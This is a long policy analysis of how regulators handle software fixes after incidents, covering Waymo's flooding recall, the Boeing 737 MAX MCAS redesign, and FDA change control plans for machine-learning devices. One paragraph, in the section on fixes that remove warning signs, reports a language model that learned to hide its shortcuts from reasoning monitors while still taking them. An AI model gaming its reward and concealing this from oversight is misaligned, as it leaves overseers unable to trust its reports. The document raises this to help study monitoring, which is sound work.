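Waymo does not seem to have followed up with a final remedy for cars driving onto flooded roads. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), an 11 May letter replying to Waymo's recall report, lists the remedy as not supplied and requires an amended report. No final remedy had become public by early December, although Waymo may have changed the software without announcing it.

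The company was still relying on restrictions seven months after the first incident. On 18 November it suspended its Bay Area service because of heavy rain and local flooding (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). That morning one of its cars had stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers in San Francisco, blocking one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026). Stopping was better than driving in, but it is little evidence about the April defect, which concerned faster roads.

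### What waiting costs

The argument for releasing a fix early is that the faulty version keeps harming people while engineers test its replacement. The strength of this argument depends on the numbers, and a small example shows which ones matter.

Suppose the old version causes 2 harmful events a week across the fleet. A fix that works cuts this to 0.2, but a bad one raises it to 20. The maker can recognise a bad fix after two weeks on the road and go back to the old version. The table gives the expected number of harmful events over 12 weeks for four plans:

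- release to every car at once
- release to 10 per cent of cars for two weeks, then to the rest if all is well
- test for eight more weeks, which would expose any bad fix, and then release
- do the same testing, but restrict the cars in the meantime so that the old version causes only 0.2 events a week

| Plan | Fix works | Fix is bad | Average if 5% of fixes are bad | Average if 20% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
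| Immediate | 2.4 | 60 | 5.3 | 13.9 |
| Staged | 5.6 | 27.6 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Delayed | 16.8 | 24 | 17.2 | 18.2 |
| Delayed with restriction | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Immediate release does better than staged release only if fewer than about one in eleven fixes are bad. Plain delay does worst in both averages because the old version causes 16 events during the eight weeks of testing, which is a reason for regulators not to treat waiting as the safe choice.

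But the argument assumes that the old version has to keep running as before. The last row drops that assumption and has by far the best result, but it leaves out the harm from losing the service, which may be small for a taxi and large for an insulin pump. Waymo would add that its cars crash less often than human drivers, so passengers who switch to other cars may be less safe.

The example also treats all harmful events as equally serious. If each event caused by a bad fix were 50 times as serious as the old ones (for example, a collision with a road worker rather than a car stopped in the wrong lane), plain delay would be better than staged release whenever more than about 5 per cent of fixes were bad.

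### Who carries the risk

Averages like these don't show who gets hurt. A passenger has at least chosen to ride in a driverless car, but a road worker has not agreed to take part in a trial of its software. If the maker runs the trial in one city, it can supervise the cars more closely, but that city's residents bear the risk for everyone else.

A maker can reply that delaying the fix also puts people at risk without asking them, and from a fault it already knows about, so the worker is in danger either way. This is a fair reply when the old version can't be restricted. When it can be, as on freeways, the maker is choosing to run the trial for the sake of the service, and it should have to disclose that.

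The other serious objection is that the worst harms show up too late. If a new version caused deaths at ten times the rate of human drivers, a trial covering 100,000 miles a week would run for about 92 weeks on average before its first death. No company would keep a fix in trial that long. Staged release is good at catching frequent faults but nearly useless against rare, deadly ones, so the maker has to deal with those before release or add an independent safeguard against them.

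Tracking near misses helps warn of a deadly fault only if that fault also causes near misses. One of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision. According to Claims Journal, a car had followed a police officer's directions, and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Routine counts would probably have given little warning of that.

### When the fix removes the warning sign

Some fixes make the monitoring results look better without making the system safer. Suppose a self-driving car asks remote staff for help when it is unsure about a row of cones, and the maker counts these requests as near misses. After an incident, the maker retrains the network on closed lanes, and requests fall by 90 per cent. The network may have learned to recognise closures, or it may have become more confident without becoming more accurate, in which case the cars enter closed lanes as often as before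 but rarely ask for help first.

Something similar can happen in language models. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed its shortcuts openly less often, but it left a larger share of the shortcuts it took unmentioned.

The Therac-20's blown fuses show how useful such a sign can be. They annoyed the staff and looked like an electrical problem, but a repair that stopped them from blowing would have removed both the protection and the only visible trace of the software fault.

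Restrictions also hide faults. While Waymo's cars stay off freeways, they will not enter closed freeway lanes, so the absence of such incidents is no evidence about the software.

The maker can protect itself by keeping at least one measure that the fix cannot influence. For closed lanes, it could compare the cars' recorded positions with the road agency's list of closures, which does not depend on what the cars detected. It could also keep the old version running in the background after the release. If the old version would have requested help at 50 closures a week and the new one requests it at five, reviewers can check whether the new version was right to proceed without help at the other 45.

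### Dynamic certification

A staged release normally ends when every car has the new version. Under a proposal called dynamic certification, the stages continue for as long as the system is in use. The regulator approves specific uses in specific contexts, such as carrying passengers on dry freeways by day, and adds or removes approvals as evidence comes in.

Testing under this proposal has three stages. Engineers first work with models and in the laboratory, while the design is still easy to change. They then try the system in the real world under close supervision, seeking out hard conditions to learn where it fails. In the last stage, the system operates normally within its approved pairs while the maker keeps monitoring it. A failure on the road may send the system back to supervised testing or take a context off the list.

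The early models are useful because they show what engineers have to measure in the later stages. For example, suppose a delivery drone must land at once if it loses its radio link, and a ground robot occupies 1 in 100 of the places where the drone might land. If the chance of losing the link is *p* in each of the 100 steps of a flight, the chance of landing on the robot is about 100 × *p* × 0.01, which is *p*. To keep that chance below 1 in 10,000, the engineers need a link that fails less than once in 10,000 steps. By the rule for silence above, about 30,000 steps without a lost link would support that with 95 per cent confidence, if failures are independent.

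After a fix meant to keep self-driving cars out of closed freeway lanes, the regulator might first let the cars back onto freeways, including some with roadworks, with a trained specialist on board. Once they have encountered 3,000 closed lanes without entering one, the regulator could allow driverless trips by day, and later at night. Starting on freeways without roadworks would be safer at first, but it wouldn't test how the cars handle closures, so the regulator would have to guess whether the next stage was safe.

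The proposal borrows from drug approval, in which small supervised trials come before general use. But a drug stays the same molecule throughout its trials, while driving software may change every few weeks, and after each change it is again unclear how much of the earlier record still applies. A workable version would therefore need a rule for which stages the system must repeat after each kind of fix. Narrowing the operating domain need not require repeating any, but a system with a retrained perception network should probably return to supervised driving, at least in contexts where its mistakes could kill someone.

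## Changes to certified software in aviation, nuclear power, rail and industry

Regulators of aircraft, reactors, trains and industrial plant have long had rules for what a maker must repeat after a change. They developed these rules for hardware and hand-written software. The maker usually does a change impact analysis first to find out what the change could affect, then compares the result with a threshold to see whether the change needs fresh approval.

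### Tracing what a change can affect

Suppose an airliner's thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, can open only when the software registers the aircraft as on the ground, meaning that the wheels carry more than a set weight. After a light touchdown on a wet runway, the reversers stay locked and the aircraft runs off the end. The maker responds by changing one number in the software to lower the set weight.

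Engineers then work outwards from that number.

1. *Requirements.* Certified software comes with records that link each piece of code to the requirements it serves and the tests that check it. This number serves two requirements, that the reversers open promptly after landing and that they stay locked in flight.
2. *Interfaces.* The wheel brakes, the cabin-pressure system and the spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift) all use the same on-ground signal, so the change affects when they act too.
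3. *Hazards.* A reverser that opens in flight can destroy the aircraft. The engineers have to check whether a sensor error could now produce a false on-ground signal more easily.
4. *Repeat work.* They review and retest the changed code and every program that uses the signal. Old tests of the cabin lighting still count, if the lighting doesn't use it.
5. *Approval and documents.* They decide who must approve the change, and update the pilots' checklists and the maintenance manual.

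If 300 of the aircraft's 5,000 software tests trace to the signal, the analysis lets engineers skip the other 4,700. But if nobody recorded that the cabin-pressure program uses the signal, they will skip that program's tests.

The maker could instead give the reversers their own on-ground signal and leave the shared one unchanged. That takes more new code but affects far fewer systems, so a larger edit can be easier to justify than a smaller one.

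Under DO-178C, aviation's software standard, developers trace requirements and analyse timing, data flow and control flow to find the area affected by a change, then verify that area again. US Federal Aviation Administration Order 8110.49 added checks on memory, development tools and the barriers that stop one program from interfering with another. A change can also make unchanged code more critical. If a program could previously cause only a nuisance but can now cause a crash, its old tests may no longer be strict enough.

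### When a change needs fresh approval

Under US aviation rules (14 CFR 21.93), a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. The new reverser threshold would be a major change, however few lines of code were edited. The maker can get a minor change approved by a method the FAA has already accepted, but for a major change it must show again that the affected areas comply.

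A separate rule, 14 CFR 21.101, determines which edition of the safety requirements applies. A significant change generally must meet the current edition in the areas it affects, while other changes may be allowed to meet an older one. A change counts as significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions behind its certification.

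eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59) lets operators of US nuclear plants make many changes without the regulator's prior approval. An operator needs a licence amendment if the plant's technical specifications must change or if the change meets any of eight criteria. Four cover a "more than minimal" increase in the frequency or consequences of accidents or equipment malfunctions. Two cover new types of accident and malfunctions with new results. The last two cover limits on the barriers that contain radioactive material, and departures from the approved methods of analysis. An operator that decides it needs no amendment must record why and report the change, usually within 24 months.

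The criterion about new results matters for software. Suppose a plant has two independent analogue controllers, each of which fails on 1 demand in 100, so both fail on 1 in 10,000. The operator replaces them with two digital controllers that run the same program and each fail on 1 demand in 1,000. If half of those failures come from a shared bug, both controllers fail on about 1 demand in 2,000. That is five times as often as before, even though each controller fails a tenth as often. If the safety analysis covered only the loss of one controller, the operator would need approval for the change, because losing both would be a new result.

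In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed letting operators use probabilistic risk estimates in these decisions. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC aimed to consider a final rule around the end of the year or early in 2027. Such estimates can draw on long failure records for pumps and valves, but for new software the crucial figure may be a guess, like the one-half in this example.

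In European rail, Regulation 402/2013 leaves the first judgement to whoever proposes the change. If the change affects safety, the proposer uses six criteria to decide whether it is significant:

- how bad a credible worst-case failure would be
- how novel the change is, for the industry or for the organisation
- how complex it is
- whether the organisation can monitor it in use and intervene
- whether the organisation can reverse it
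- how it adds up with recent changes that were not significant individually

A significant change requires a full risk assessment, which an independent body checks. The last criterion prevents a company from splitting a large change into small ones. Together, ten changes that each increase the risk by 2 per cent would increase it by about 22 per cent. Under the nuclear rule, by contrast, operators compare each change with a safety analysis that already includes the earlier ones, so a series of minimal increases could in principle add up to a large one.

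IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a system that acts only on demand, level 1 allows up to one failure in ten demands, and level 4 fewer than one in 10,000. After a software change, the standard highly recommends an impact analysis and fresh verification of the changed module at every level. It makes no recommendation about re-validating the complete system at level 1, but recommends it at level 2 and highly recommends it at levels 3 and 4. The developer must also return to the development stage that the change affects and redo the work from there, so correcting a wrong requirement means starting again from the requirements.

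These thresholds suit upgrades better than fixes made after an accident. They mostly measure whether a change makes the system worse than its existing safety analysis describes. A sensible fix usually improves the system, so it may not cross any threshold, even if the accident has shown that the analysis was wrong. Regulators then have to use other powers to reopen the analysis, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

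### The plan after the first 737 MAX crash

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those of its predecessor, the 737 NG, and sit higher and further forward. In tight turns and near a stall, they made the control column feel lighter than FAA rules allow. Boeing corrected this with a hand-written software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

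On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a badly calibrated sensor, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could counter this with a switch, but MCAS could push again five seconds after they released it, according to the FAA's summary of the review (2020). All 189 people on board died. According to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), Boeing had considered repeated activations during development and judged them no worse than one, because it assumed the pilot would fully cancel each push.

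As a first remedy, the FAA ordered airlines on 7 November to adopt a revised pilot procedure for a stabilizer that moves by itself. It also told Boeing to work on the software. The FAA had some reason to think the procedure would be enough, because a different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, cut power to the stabilizer motor and landed safely.

In a risk estimate completed in December, the FAA predicted at least 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed the flaw, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA also concluded 99 out of 100 crews could follow the new procedure and react within 10 seconds.

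If the estimated 15 crashes all came from the 1 crew in 100 that reacted too slowly, the estimate would have risen to 150 if 10 crews in 100 were too slow. The evidence that 99 crews in 100 would react in time was thin. Only two crews were known to have met the fault, and one of them had crashed, although neither had the new instructions. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 crews in 100 would cope, the FAA would have needed to test 299 crews in a simulator without a failure.

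Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, later defended the decision to keep the 737 MAX flying by citing the emergency order to pilots, as Aerospace America reports. The FAA also expected the danger to be temporary. FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* reports that by February 2019 Boeing and the FAA had agreed on a software fix, to be ready by 12 April.

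Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later. The second crash was strong evidence against the risk estimate. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 300 aircraft flew for the 132 days between the crashes, which adds up to 108 aircraft-years. At the estimated rate, the chance of another crash in that time would have been about 1 per cent.

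The interim procedure also had a weakness. After cutting power to the motor, the pilots had to move the stabilizer with a hand wheel. The Ethiopian first officer tried this and said it wasn't working. Boeing later gave the FAA's advisory board figures showing that turning the wheel could take more than 50 pounds of force, even within the aircraft's normal range of flight.

### What Boeing changed in MCAS

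The final version differed from the original in three main ways.

| Original MCAS | Final MCAS |
|---|---|
| Used one sensor | Compares both, and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
| Could activate again after each correction by the pilot | Activates once each time the angle becomes too high |
| Could keep adding movement to the stabilizer | Stops while the pilot can still control the nose with the column alone |

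When the sensors roughly agree, the software takes the two current readings and its own previous result and uses the middle value. Suppose the previous result was 5 degrees and the sensors now read 4 and 9. These readings are close enough to pass the comparison, so the software uses 5 again and the jump to 9 has no effect.

The change to the sensors addresses the diagnosed cause. The limit on movement would help even if the diagnosis were incomplete, as the Therac-25's radiation-detecting circuit would. If one sensor fails in a way the aircraft can detect, MCAS continues to operate using the other. If that sensor then gives a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down once, by no more than 2.5 degrees. The FAA considered two such independent failures on one flight extremely improbable.

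### What further analysis found

In May 2019 the FAA's advisory board, a team of experts who had not worked on the original certification, reviewed the data for an early version of the new software. The board was highly confident that the software did what the requirements specified and had no additional unsafe functions.

The board had assumed, however, that the requirements were complete. Later, FAA staff and Boeing simulated faults in the flight computer's processor and memory and found that these could also drive the nose down. The faults were very unlikely, but the pilots would have to react quickly to survive one. Boeing reclassified them as potentially catastrophic and had the aircraft's two flight computers check each other's stabilizer commands. Neither crash had involved these faults, but they could have led to a similar accident even with both sensors working.

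The review also found faults outside MCAS. Some wires to the stabilizer ran closer together than a 2007 rule allowed, so Boeing rerouted wiring in 12 areas. A warning that the two sensors disagreed was supposed to be standard but worked only on aircraft with an optional display. The board found that Boeing's combined safety analysis had left out how the spoilers interact with MCAS and the stabilizer. Boeing had relevant data but had not submitted it as evidence.

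The fix caused new problems. During Boeing's test flights with the new software, a light warned of a stabilizer problem that didn't exist, because the two computers were working from slightly different data. Boeing revised the software so that the light would come on only when it should. To reduce false alarms from another check, it also had the standby computer use commands from the active one, and then added a monitor to detect corrupt commands.

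Another proposed improvement failed its tests. The control column shakes to warn pilots of a stall, but a faulty sensor can make it shake continuously. Some foreign regulators suggested letting pilots stop the shaking by pulling a circuit breaker. In 42 simulator tests, FAA crews could not reach the breaker with their belts and harnesses properly fastened, and one evaluator had to leave his seat. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker stopped the shaking but introduced new hazards that the crew did not detect. The FAA rejected the proposal because it judged pulling the breaker to be more dangerous than the shaking.

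Many of the new design's consequences were outside the software. Airlines could previously fly with one of the two flight computers out of service, but now both had to work before take-off. Boeing revised or added eight checklists, and maintenance staff had to perform a new check every 6,000 flight hours.

The FAA also had to repeat its evaluation of pilot training. Its evaluators had tried an early version of the fix in 2019 and concluded that pilots needed no extra flight training, provided the software did not change again. It changed several times, so the FAA and regulators from Brazil, Canada and the European Union carried out a new evaluation in September 2020 and this time required simulator sessions. The aircraft's long period out of service was also a reason for the sessions. The board noted that Boeing had proposed a one-time session partly because of it.

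### The tests before the return to service

The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020. By its own figures, the review took more than 22 months and occupied more than 40 staff full time. They put in over 60,000 hours, including about 50 hours of the FAA's own flight or simulator tests, and analysed more than 4,000 hours of testing by Boeing, which the FAA describes in one place as flight and simulator testing and in another as flight testing. Airlines had to install the software, reroute the wiring, test both sensors and make a check flight before carrying passengers, and pilots had to complete the training.

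The hours alone could not show that the aircraft was safe. Even 4,000 representative hours without a catastrophic failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that such failures happen less than once in about 1,300 hours. The usual target in aviation is about one in a billion hours. Most of the safety case therefore relied on the design and on analyses of which combinations of failures could cause a crash.

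The tests with airline pilots were also small, with four crews who each faced at least four of seven failure scenarios. Even if all four crews coped with a given scenario, the share of all crews who would fail it could still be as high as 53 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Such tests are good at revealing confusing warnings, but they can't establish that nearly all crews would cope. The new design made this limitation less important, because the aircraft's survival no longer depended on how quickly the pilots reacted.

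### Criticism of the review, and the FAA's replies

The FAA classed the MCAS redesign as neither substantial nor significant. It reasoned that the change was not extensive enough to require a complete new investigation, and that the aircraft's general configuration and the assumptions behind its certification remained the same. This was a fair description of what Boeing had changed, but the classification did not reflect that the crashes had disproved the assumption about how pilots would respond.

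A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators recommended that the rules require every change to be assessed for its effects on the whole aircraft, including its crew and maintenance. The FAA replied that this was a matter for future policy and that its review of the MAX had already examined how the systems interacted.

In practice, the FAA went well beyond the changed code. It had Boeing combine its separate safety studies into one document on the speed trim system, which includes MCAS. According to HSToday, the FAA demanded this because of a series of complex issues from several safety reviews. Until then, tracing a fault from a sensor to the stabilizer had meant cross-referencing several documents. Even for hand-written software, the records that an impact analysis depends on can be hard to use.

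Other critics doubted that the FAA was the right judge. DOT OIG, the US Transportation Department's watchdog, found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. Relatives of the victims and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticised the agency's review and its alleged closeness to Boeing, FLYING reports. For this review, however, the FAA made every finding of compliance itself, without delegating any to Boeing's staff, and brought in outside experts. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) carried out its own extended design review, summarised in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021).

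The FAA's use of old evidence is easier to fault. The agency cited more than 170 million flight hours on the 737 NG as evidence that the MAX's similar crew-alerting system was safe. Those hours are good evidence for the alerts in ordinary use, but the crews of both crashed aircraft had faced a burst of alerts while MCAS was pushing the nose down, and the NG has no MCAS. The stronger argument was that the new MCAS would no longer create that combination.

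The MAX had no fatal crash in its first four years back in service, which suggests that the fix worked. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because factory workers had not refitted its bolts, a failure that no study of the changes to MCAS could have predicted.

### What goes wrong with trained weights

Boeing and the FAA could do all this because MCAS was a set of rules that people could read. Engineers could find the line that allowed repeated activation, change it, and list the programs that used its result, but they can't do any of these things inside a neural network.

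Suppose an aircraft's camera system for finding the runway performs badly in rain. If the software were hand-written, particular pieces of code would implement the requirement to work in rain. A neural network uses the same weights to meet every requirement, so after the maker retrains it on pictures of wet runways, the impact analysis can't rule out an effect on any of them.

Engineers normally work out what a change can affect and then choose the tests, but with a retrained network they have to run the tests to find out what the change affected. Until then, they cannot tell whether the change is minor or major. A new labelling rule or an updated training program can cause the same problem, even if the pictures stay the same.

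Retesting everything is possible but laborious. To be 99 per cent confident that the network fails less than once in 1,000 approaches in one kind of conditions, the maker needs 4,603 independent approaches in those conditions without a failure. If the network has to work in 20 kinds of conditions, the total is 92,060. The maker can replay recordings instead of flying new approaches, but only recordings that the engineers did not use to develop the fix.

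Impact analysis still works outside the network. Engineers can list every program that uses the runway position and retest each with the new network. If a separate monitor compares the camera-based position with satellite navigation, the old proof for that monitor also still holds, though the maker has to check that the new network doesn't trigger the monitor so often that pilots stop trusting it.

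### What aviation bodies propose for learned components

The main attempt to fill this gap is a joint standard from SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation electronics. Their committee began work in 2019. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a standard would need before learned components could go into safety-critical systems.

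The standard has two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but it is unclear whether the committee met it. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a separate study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, with a target of June 2027.

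EASA's 2024 concept paper proposes "learning assurance", which extends the evidence beyond the code to the data and the training. The maker specifies the conditions in which the component will operate, shows that the data represent them, and tests whether the trained model performs well on data it has not seen. The maker then has to verify the version that will run on the aircraft's hardware, because converting a model for a smaller computer can change its outputs. EASA published a first proposal for formal specifications in November 2025.

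The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed in use, from learning systems, which keep changing. A maker that retrains a learned system after an incident has a definite new version to test and submit for approval, and can keep the old one for comparison. A learning system could change its behaviour during flight without anyone deciding that it should, so there would be no obvious moment to start an impact analysis.

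Learning assurance would let the maker trace the requirement about rain to a set of rainy pictures, and those pictures to a training run. After an incident, the trace could show that the maker had too few pictures of wet runways at night. But the trace ends at the training run, so it can't show which other behaviour will change when the maker adds the missing pictures. The new version therefore still needs the full set of tests.

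## Changes to medical devices that use machine learning

Medical regulators deal with retrained networks far more often than aviation regulators do. According to *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026), the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,247 entries in December 2025, 956 of them in radiology. Software that reads scans usually informs a doctor, who may notice a mistake. A controller, such as an insulin pump that sets doses automatically, acts without that check. The FDA's rules for changes cover both types of device.

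About 94 per cent of the listed devices reached the market by the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. If the maker later changes the device, it must decide whether the new version needs another 510(k). If so, it may not sell that version until the FDA clears it. High-risk devices go through premarket approval instead, where the threshold for FDA review of changes is lower, and most changes that affect safety or effectiveness need the agency's agreement.

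### When a change needs a new submission

A device needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, for better or worse, or if the change is a major change in intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) presents this test as a flowchart that manufacturers work through themselves.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
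| 1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? | Keep a record | Go on |
| 2. Does it only return the device to its cleared specification? | Keep a record | Go on |
| 3a. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control? | Submit | Go on |
| 3b. Does it create, alter or require a safeguard against serious harm? | Submit | Go on |
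| 4. Could it significantly affect clinical function or performance? | Submit | Usually keep a record |

Serious harm here means death, permanent impairment or an injury that needs professional treatment. A maker cannot easily get past question 3 by arguing that a failure would be rare, because the FDA considers that traditional statistics cannot give the probability of a software failure. If the maker cannot estimate the overall probability of harm, it should judge the risk by severity alone.

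One of the FDA's examples is an infusion pump with a single alarm for a blocked line. The maker replaces that alarm with two, so that nurses can tell whether the blockage is upstream or downstream. The change is an improvement, but it needs a new 510(k) because it alters a safeguard against serious harm.

If the maker's analysis shows that a change could significantly affect safety, the maker has to submit the change to the FDA even if every test succeeds. The maker also compares each new version with the last one the FDA cleared, rather than with the previous version, so small changes count together, as they do under the European rail rule.

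Under the FDA's rules, a maker that changes a device to significantly affect its safety, for example in response to adverse events, will probably need a new 510(k) whatever the flowchart shows. In aviation and nuclear power, by contrast, a fix may cross no threshold, because it improves the system.

### Returning a device to its specification

Under the second question, many repairs can go ahead without review. The FDA illustrates this with two cases of the same malfunction. A laboratory analyser stores details of its chemicals in a table. Once the table is full, the software merges new records with old ones instead of overwriting them.

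In the first case, a programmer made a coding error. The correction makes the device do what its specification already required, so the maker records the change and needs no new 510(k). In the second, a badly worded software requirement led to the faulty code. The maker rewrites the requirement and adds a separate database, so the maker has to go on to question 3. The distinction is reasonable because, in the first case, the FDA had already cleared a device that was meant to behave correctly.

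This exemption is in some tension with the rule about adverse events, since a fix made after an injury may also only restore the device to its specification. For recalls, the FDA advises that a correction may need a new 510(k) if it alters the device "rather than simply restoring it", which suggests that a true restoration is exempt even after an incident.

A learned component rarely has a specification detailed enough to establish whether a fix only returns the device to that specification. Suppose an arrhythmia detector has to catch 95 per cent of dangerous heart rhythms, and it misses one in a patient who dies. The detector may still meet its specification, which allows five misses in a hundred. No requirement covered that rhythm, so retraining the network to recognise it goes beyond the specification. The maker then reaches question 4, where the FDA's example of an enhanced arrhythmia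 detector needs a new 510(k).

The exemption is more troubling when it does seem to apply. Suppose hospitals buy new sensors, the detector's success rate falls to 90 per cent, and retraining brings it back to 95. The device again meets its specified success rate, but out of 1,000 dangerous rhythms, the retrained version might catch 80 that the old version missed but miss 30 that it caught.

The FDA tells makers to assess the overall effect of a restoration, and suggests using questions 3 and 4 to do it. It also warns that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the claimed performance stays the same. Retraining a whole network is arguably closer to a rewrite than to fixing a coding error.

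### Changes approved in advance

In December 2022 Congress allowed makers to submit a predetermined change control plan together with a device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can make the planned changes without another submission. For devices with premarket approval, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that this exemption applies only if the change is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

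The FDA gave detailed advice on these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The August 2025 reissue keeps the same three-part plan but, according to The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025), removes references to the Biden administration's AI policy.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. A change described as "improve the model" would be too vague. The maker states how often it expects to make each change, whether the software will install it automatically, and whether every device will get the same version. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

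The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will carry out each change:

- *Data.* The maker explains where new data will come from and how it will establish the right answer for each case. It keeps test data away from the developers, generally using different hospitals from those that supplied the training data.
- *Retraining.* It identifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a shift in the incoming data.
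- *Performance evaluation.* It fixes the measures, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria. It also checks that parts of the specification unrelated to the change still hold.
- *Update procedure.* It explains how it will install the new version, inform users and monitor results. The FDA also asks whether the maker has a plan for going back to the old version.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. It resembles a change impact analysis, but the manufacturer writes it before the new version exists. For a retrained network, the manufacturer can only predict the side effects at that stage, so the FDA's main protection is to agree on the tests beforehand.

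If a device maker releases a significant change that its plan does not cover and has not obtained a new authorisation, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law. The FDA can then seek to seize it or obtain an injunction.

### A plan in use: fewer false alarms in intensive care

One of the FDA's examples is software that reads a patient's heart trace, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a bedside monitor. A learned component sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The maker wants to reduce false alarms by retraining the component on more data, so it puts that change in its plan. The new version must give significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) must stay within a fixed margin of the original's.

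The FDA uses letters instead of numbers, so suppose the original version detects 90 per cent of episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points. The maker collects data, retrains the component and tests it on 1,000 episodes that the developers have never seen. The original version detects 900 of them and the new version detects 890.

The new version is 1 point worse in this test, but the true difference may be larger. If it caught 40 episodes that the original missed, and missed 50 that the original caught, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss extends to 2.9 points, just inside the margin. If false alarms also fell significantly, the maker updates the labelling, informs the hospitals, installs the new version and records what it did. With only 300 episodes in the same proportions, the interval would extend to 4.4 points, and the new version would fail.

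Even the passing version misses 50 episodes in 1,000 that used to set off an alarm. If most of them came from one group of patients, the overall figure would not show it. The FDA therefore asks device makers which high-risk groups they need to evaluate separately.

The FDA wants each new version compared with both the original and the latest version. If the maker compared it only with the previous one, five updates could each lose 2 points of sensitivity and still pass, lowering sensitivity from 90 to 80 per cent.

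In a second scenario, the retrained component turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker would like to advertise this, but the plan includes neither the claim nor a method for testing it, so the maker must file a new submission.

### When the new version misses its criteria

The FDA wants the protocol to commit the maker in advance to what it will do if a change fails its acceptance criteria. If the maker can't resolve the failure, it records the result and does not install the change. It may repeat the test if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted data file.

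The maker also can't avoid a new submission by switching methods. In another FDA example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a different reference standard (the method of establishing the right answer) from the one in its protocol. The change then needs a new submission, even though the plan listed it.

A maker could still keep retraining a model until a version passes by luck, just as a developer could keep trying edits against the same replay until one passes. The FDA asks what the maker will do to prevent bias if it uses the same test data more than once, but sets no limit on the number of attempts.

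When an ordinary improvement is unproven, the maker can sensibly keep the old version because the FDA has already accepted it. After an incident, though, the old version is the one that failed. A rule against installing an unproven fix is still right, but it leaves patients exposed to the original fault, so the maker needs another way to protect them, such as restricting the device's use or withdrawing it.

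### Whether a plan can cover a fix after an incident

The FDA's advice does not rule this out. A plan may include changes intended to maintain or improve safety, and the FDA asks makers how they will respond to unexpected deficiencies and previously unknown risks. But the fix must be one of the changes listed in the plan.

The main argument for using a plan is that the maker chose the tests before it knew which result it would need. After an incident, a company that wants its device back in use has a strong incentive to find its own evidence convincing. If its fix lowers sensitivity by 4 points, it may then decide that a loss of up to 5 points is acceptable. With an authorised plan, it can't change that margin without going back to the FDA.

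Approving changes in advance can also make repairs faster. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that a fixed approval process suits learned systems poorly, and that advance approval lets makers refine a model with real-world data without resubmitting the device each time. Patients who depend on the device benefit if a sound repair arrives sooner.

The plan for the ventilator software, for example, lists retraining for patients with a particular condition, because the maker originally had too little data about them. If the software gave such a patient a harmful recommendation, the maker would already have an authorised type of change and an agreed way to test it.

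But incidents are often unforeseen. Suppose the harmful recommendation came from a loose sensor that sent a plausible but false reading. Retraining for the listed condition would not help. The maker might need to add a guard that rejects such readings. That would be a new safeguard against serious harm, and it would need a new 510(k) unless the plan already included it.

Even if the plan lists the right change, its tests may be too weak to show whether a fix works. Suppose only five of the 1,000 test episodes for the bedside alarm resemble the one in the incident. Missing all five would lower overall sensitivity by at most half a percentage point, well within the 3-point margin. An updated alarm that still misses them could therefore pass, even though the maker did not adjust the tests to suit its fix.

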